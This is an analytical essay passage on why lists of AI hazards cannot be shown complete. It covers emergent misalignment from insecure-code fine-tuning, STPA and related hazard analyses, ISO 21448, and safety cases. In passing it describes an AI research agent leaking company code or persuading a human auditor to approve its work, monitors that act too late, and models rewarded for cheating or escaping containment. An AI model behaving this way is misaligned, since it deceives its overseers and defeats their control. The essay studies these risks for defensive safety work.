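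Emergent misalignment is a good test of this warning. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, each with two seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became clearly misaligned both times, and they came from the only two model families above 200 billion weights. Three others did so with one seed but not the other. In one run, for example, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 2.06 points lower on a ten-point alignment scale than a model trained on secure code. In the other, the difference was 0.99 points, which was not statistically significant. Someone who had tried the experiment once on a small model would probably have concluded that the hazard didn't exist.

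The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the three. It is just as large but has not been trained to act as an assistant, so size alone doesn't determine the outcome.

Whether tests on a small model reveal the hazard also depends on the training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which a Qwen model with 32 billion weights showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice.

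Extrapolating from small models can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Wei and colleagues describe a technique for teaching models to follow instructions that made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Another team soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design, so the size at which it starts to help isn't fixed.

Small models are most useful for predicting quantities that already vary among them. If the chance of getting a token right rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7 over three sizes, a developer can extend the trend. But a developer can't tell from ten small models that all fail completely at what size success begins. Zhao and colleagues' single-layer transformers never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them, so more runs of that kind would not have helped predict what three-layer models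 could do.

### Good networks that no algorithm can find

A proof that a good network exists doesn't show that training will find it. In 2022 Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved that for some problems there are accurate and stable networks that no algorithm can compute from data. A network is *stable* if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. According to the University of Cambridge, more data or computing power would not make these networks computable.

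The difficulty arises because a computer works with approximations to real numbers. Suppose a program can read any number of a real number's digits and must print 1 if the number is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. If the number is exactly 0, the program reads only zeros. However many it reads, the next digit might be a 1, so it can never safely print 0. In the same way, the right network can depend on details of a problem that no finite approximation can determine.

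Colbrook, Antun and Hansen studied problems such as reconstructing a medical image from a limited number of measurements. They proved that for some classes of problem, no training algorithm can produce a network that is correct to, say, four digits with better than even odds. One algorithm can achieve three digits but may need unlimited data, and another can achieve two digits with limited data. For many purposes two digits would be enough. They also identified conditions under which an algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) mentions one such case, the reconstruction of images from a sparse set of scanner measurements.

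*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related theorem about classifiers. For many simple classification problems, any training procedure that fixes the network's layout in advance will produce a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, although networks that are both accurate and stable exist. A proof that a good network exists therefore does not show that training will produce one.

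Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, distinguish problems that no algorithm can solve from those that some algorithm can solve but no learning method is guaranteed to solve from data. They prove that the second kind of failure is unavoidable in general for networks with real-valued weights. It disappears when they restrict the problem to rounded numbers, as on any actual computer, or require only an approximately correct network. They warn that no algorithm can determine in general which rounded values faithfully represent the original problem.

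Like the theorems of Turing and Rice, these results apply to whole classes of problems, and they leave open whether a particular training run will succeed. They give no reason to think that emergent misalignment or a sudden gain in arithmetic was impossible to predict. Developers were surprised because they had not yet done the relevant runs or had not thought to ask the relevant questions.

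## Whether a list of hazards can be called complete

Nobody tested for emergent misalignment before 2025 because nobody had thought of it. Engineers in older industries try not to rely on someone thinking of a hazard in time. They carry out a *hazard analysis*, in which a team follows a set procedure to list the ways a system could do harm. Some claim that their list is complete. Whether they are right depends on what the procedure assumes and how much the claim covers.

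### FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

Suppose a pump fills a tank with flammable liquid, and a controller switches the pump on and off based on a level sensor.

In a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the team lists the components, the ways each can fail, and what would follow. A tank's sensor might stick at "half full", and the tank would overflow. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to notice, then multiply the scores. A stuck sensor with scores of 9, 3 and 6 gets 162 and a dripping seal with 3, 6 and 2 gets 36, so the team deals with the sensor first. FMEA takes the list of components as given and assumes that harm starts when one of them fails. An FMEA of Ariane 5 would probably have included a measuring unit that stops working, but a team thinking of broken parts would have listed the spare unit as the remedy.

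In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), the team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and states what should happen in each. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For "reverse flow", the team asks whether liquid could run back through the pump when the power fails, a question that a list of components might never suggest. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that the method needs well-defined sections with a clear design intent. Nobody decided what the numbers in the twentieth layer of a language model should be, so a team would have no intended value against which to judge "more" or "less".

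*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), it rests on her view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and departments. For each command, it asks whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. For example, "Run the pump" is dangerous if the tank is already full, or if the command continues after the tank has filled. Finally, the team asks why the controller might act in any of these unsafe ways.

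A tank can overflow because its sensor is stuck, a cause that both STPA and FMEA would find. It can also overflow when every part works as its maker intended, if the sensor reports every ten minutes and the tank fills in eight. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives cases like the second as a reason to use STPA on AI.

The four questions about each command cover every logical possibility, but STPA takes the diagram and the list of losses as given, so a team can't ask about a command it forgot to draw. The team also has to ask each question for every circumstance that might arise, and nobody has a complete list of those. The last step is even harder when a trained network gives the commands. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that the steps of STPA match the parts of a conventional system but need a new interpretation for a trained network. An engineer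 can read the pump controller's program to see why it might start the pump late, but can't do the same with a network's weights.

### Hazard analysis at AI companies

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. To see what such a method would add, Mylius applied one to a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sketch concerned an AI agent that does research inside the company that made it, and the loss to prevent was a leak of the company's code.

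The analysis started from 18 hazards and traced a few unsafe commands back to causes that the sketch did not make explicit. Security staff might notice a leak but delay shutting the agent down, because research managers want the work finished and the staff lack the authority to overrule them. A command to clear the agent's memory might fail without anyone checking. The agent might talk a human auditor into approving its work. These causes lie in the organisation, the software and human psychology, and testing the model alone would be unlikely to reveal them.

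This is modest evidence for STPA. Mylius acknowledges that the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. No second team spent the same amount of time without STPA, so part of the gain may come from the extra effort. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although important defects are easier to recognise after an incident.

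Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent at an imaginary AI company, which they pieced together from real companies' published documents. Using one of the methods, which looks for gaps in a plan, they found about 50. For example, the documents named someone who could widen a system's use before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it. Using STPA, they found that a command to stop an agent may come too late if the monitoring program reviews the agent's work only after a session ends.

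The remaining method, the *functional resonance analysis method* (FRAM), looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in people's work. For example, staff delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, grant exceptions to get work done, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressures act on every safeguard, so the safeguards all weaken together. A new model can also replace an old one overnight while the monitors are still set up for the old one.

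The researchers had no access to a real company and did not confirm that any of this happens. But their list includes a warning within the organisation that never reaches the person who could act on it, as happened at OpenAI a month later.

Carlucci and colleagues call their results "exploratory rather than exhaustive" and expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Such differences can help estimate how many hazards have been missed. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it finds half of all hazards, there are about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so both teams missed about ten. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. For hazards the estimate is usually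 too low, because both teams tend to miss the ones that are hard to imagine.

Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses, and applies STPA to the tool itself. This revealed hazards that an analysis of the original system would have missed, such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors.

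### Unsafe cars with nothing wrong with them

An emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a car and brake hard on a motorway because it isn't good enough at recognising cars, even though nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers such cases and leaves faults to another standard, ISO 26262. It notes that such weaknesses are particularly relevant to machine learning.

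ISO 21448 classifies driving situations by whether engineers have identified them and whether they make the vehicle behave dangerously. Low sun that dazzles a camera might be a known hazardous situation, and a dry, empty road a known safe one. A lorry carrying traffic lights might be an unknown hazardous situation until someone thinks of it or encounters it. Some unknown situations would be harmless.

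Engineers assess each known hazardous situation and reduce the danger, for example by improving the camera or handing control back to the driver. To find unknown hazardous situations, they vary speeds, weather and traffic in simulations and drive test cars for long distances. Each one they find moves into the known group. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), this continues until no unreasonable risk remains. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress that the number of situations in a group is not a measure of its risk. If the harm is the same, a thousand situations that each occur once in a billion kilometres pose less risk than one that occurs every day.

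Engineers use statistics to argue that the remaining unknown hazardous situations are rare enough. They set an *acceptance criterion*, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres, which they can take from traffic records. They then set a *validation target*, such as a distance that test cars must cover without behaving dangerously. If the criterion is one dangerous event per million kilometres, the rule of three gives a target of about three million kilometres without such an event.

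The argument depends on how well the tests represent real driving. Suppose a camera is dazzled for 1 per cent of driving time and there are pedestrians in the road for 2 per cent. If the two were independent, they would coincide 0.02 per cent of the time. But if the sun is low just when children walk home from school, they could coincide up to 1 per cent of the time, 50 times as often. ISO therefore requires engineers to account for such connections. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to measure the set of hazardous situations. Manufacturers must also monitor cars after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that this is partly to check their earlier estimate of the risk.

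ISO 21448 doesn't require a complete list of hazardous situations. Statistics from test driving can work without one because a car has only a few ways to behave dangerously. It can brake, steer or accelerate when it shouldn't, or fail to do so when it should, and a test driver notices most of these errors. The main unknown is which circumstances trigger them. The standard also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, so the test kilometres don't include anyone trying to make the car crash. A language model that anyone can use has many more ways to behave dangerously, and some people will deliberately try to make it do so.

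### Three claims of completeness

Someone who calls a hazard analysis complete may mean that it lists every hazard. Analysts can't establish this, because they may lack relevant facts and, as with the Aloha fuselage, can't tell which ones. For example, a language model might tell a patient that two medicines are safe to take together, and a year later doctors might discover that they are not. No analyst could have listed that danger beforehand. Even someone who knew all of medicine couldn't search through every possible prompt, because there are too many.

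The other kinds of limit weaken this claim less. Analysts can do a calculation they have neglected, and if the only way to learn how a model answers a prompt is to run it, they can run it. Rice's theorem covers programs in general, whereas a deployed model accepts inputs of limited length. Nobody has found a strongly emergent engineering failure. But missing facts and too many prompts to search are enough to undermine the claim. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

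Anyone can make a list of hazards complete by making it vague. The entry "the model gives an answer that harms somebody" covers every case but is no help. A broad entry is useful, though, when one safeguard works whatever the cause, as a containment building does when a reactor core overheats.

A more limited claim is that the list contains every hazard of a stated type within a stated domain. Suppose a shop's language model can give refunds only through a separate program, which rejects any request above £50. An engineer who reads this program and checks that the model has no other access to money can establish that the model will never give a single refund above £50, whatever customers type. The engineer doesn't have to go through the enormous number of possible prompts, or know everything that harms people, because checking whether a refund is above £50 requires no judgement about harm.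 The conclusion holds even if the model's behaviour is irreducible, because the program rejects the request however the model came to make it.

When a claim of this sort depends on the network itself, the search needed to prove it can be too large. No verifier could show that a large model will never reveal a password in any wording, and verification is NP-complete in the worst case even for simple networks. A true claim can also be worthless if it overlooks a hazard. If the shop's program limits the size of each refund but not the number, a customer could collect a hundred refunds of £50 without making the claim false.

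The remaining claim is that the chance of harm from unlisted hazards is below a stated bound. Suppose a bank's staff read 30,000 of its language model's conversations with customers, looking for any harm. If they find none from an unlisted hazard, the rule of three puts the chance of such harm below one in 10,000 conversations, with 95 per cent confidence. Intractability, irreducibility and undecidability don't rule out this claim, because it doesn't require anyone to find the hazards, derive them from the weights or search through the possible prompts.

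If the staff do find new kinds of harm, they can estimate the chance that the next conversation will contain a kind they have never seen. The method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is to divide the number of kinds that occurred exactly once by the number of conversations. Three such kinds in 30,000 conversations give a chance of about one in 10,000. Kinds that occurred only once were nearly missed, so their number indicates how many others were missed. The method does not estimate how bad a new kind of harm will be.

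This claim can also fail because of missing facts about the future. If the bank later offers the model to customers in debt, or a fraudster searches for prompts that make it fail, the 30,000 conversations no longer represent its use. The staff also have to recognise harm that nobody has described to them. In OpenAI's replays of real conversations, a second model looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so the results put no bound on how often other kinds occur. Harm from bad advice may also happen weeks later, when nobody connects it with the conversation.

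### Defeaters and residual doubts

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that a safety case concerns deployment in a given context. Mylius shows how to build one from an STPA. The system is safe if nobody suffers the listed losses, each loss is prevented if its hazards are, and so on down to individual safeguards. Each step also requires the list at that level to be complete. If a hazard is missing, the conclusion doesn't follow, however well the safeguards deal with the others.

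Bloomfield and Rushby, who study the safety of computer systems, developed a method called Assurance 2.0 that addresses this problem. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they report seeing existing kinds of case "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Their method calls for a systematic search for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't help criminals break into computers because it failed all 40 test tasks. A defeater might be that the testers gave it too little time. The developer can repeat the test with more time, weaken the claim, or record the defeater as a *residual doubt* and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

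*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how Bloomfield and Rushby judge confidence in an assurance case by the support for its claims, the search for defeaters and the residual doubts. They don't think a single number can capture it. An unlisted hazard is a defeater that nobody has found, so readers have to use the record of the search to judge how hard people looked and how much they are likely to have missed.

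Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify their confidence in part of a safety case about computer crime. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). A case with 100 such components would need 99.95 per cent in each. The researchers doubt that anyone can justify such figures for judgements about future events. Independent arguments for the same claim would help, but two arguments that rely on the same list of hazards are not independent.

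Barrett and colleagues also describe a trade-off every developer faces between how strong a safety claim is and how much confidence it deserves. Few people could be confident that a model poses no cyber risk. A weaker claim, that the chance of damage above a certain sum is at most a certain percentage, may deserve more confidence. Industries such as aviation have standards for how much evidence is enough at each level of danger, but at the time of their study no such standards existed for the most advanced AI models.

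### OpenAI's proposals

On 29 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack came to light, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises them. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, contain them in isolated computers that other models have tried to break out of, and monitor their actions live, with an automatic pause if something goes wrong. Containment and monitoring can limit harm even from hazards that nobody has listed.

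The guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. "Emergent" here means surprising, although some of the new abilities may also be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if fully implemented.

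OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it was released to the public. The company relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent harm. This helps with unlisted hazards only if the layers don't fail for the same reason, as the two units on Ariane 5 did. Carlucci and colleagues found that safeguards can weaken together, which is a reason to check regularly whether these layers could do so.

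On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would concern how reliably they can monitor a model, with *perplexity* used alongside other evaluations to set common benchmarks. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Developers can forecast perplexity before a run, which makes it convenient for a threshold. But average loss is a poor guide to particular abilities, so perplexity can't show which hazards to list.

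### Unsound, or only too ambitious?

An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. Someone could object that no safety case for a general-purpose model can meet this standard. A safety case covers a given context, but people use these models for medical questions, programming, companionship and many other things. The case has to divide possible harm into a list of hazards, and nobody can justify the premise that the list is complete for such a range of uses. The model also changes every few months, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. This objection does not depend on the impossibility theorems that Yao and Großmann use, because missing facts are enough to leave the premises unjustified.

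The opposite view is that the limits only change what a safety case should claim. A driverless car on public roads also meets endless situations, and engineers who follow ISO 21448 argue for its safety without claiming to have listed them all. A developer could likewise claim that certain actions are impossible because separate software blocks them, that other kinds of harm occur less often than a stated rate in a stated use, and that monitoring will detect a change in that use. Each claim can be sound, and critics can look for reasons to doubt it.

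This reply works well for the shop's refunds and the bank's customers. It is weaker for a model released to everyone, because the people who decide on the release also need to know about the uses that the claims leave out. The comparison with cars fails at the same point. Engineers can use traffic records to see how many accidents people tolerate and set an acceptable risk, and a few accidents during testing would reveal a car that is worse. Nobody can set an acceptable rate for AI-assisted epidemics from past records, or wait for a few to occur during testing. For harm on that scale, a bound from trial runs isn't enough. The developer has to show either that the model lacks an ability the harm requires, which has to be shown again for every new model, or that something outside the model would stop the harm.
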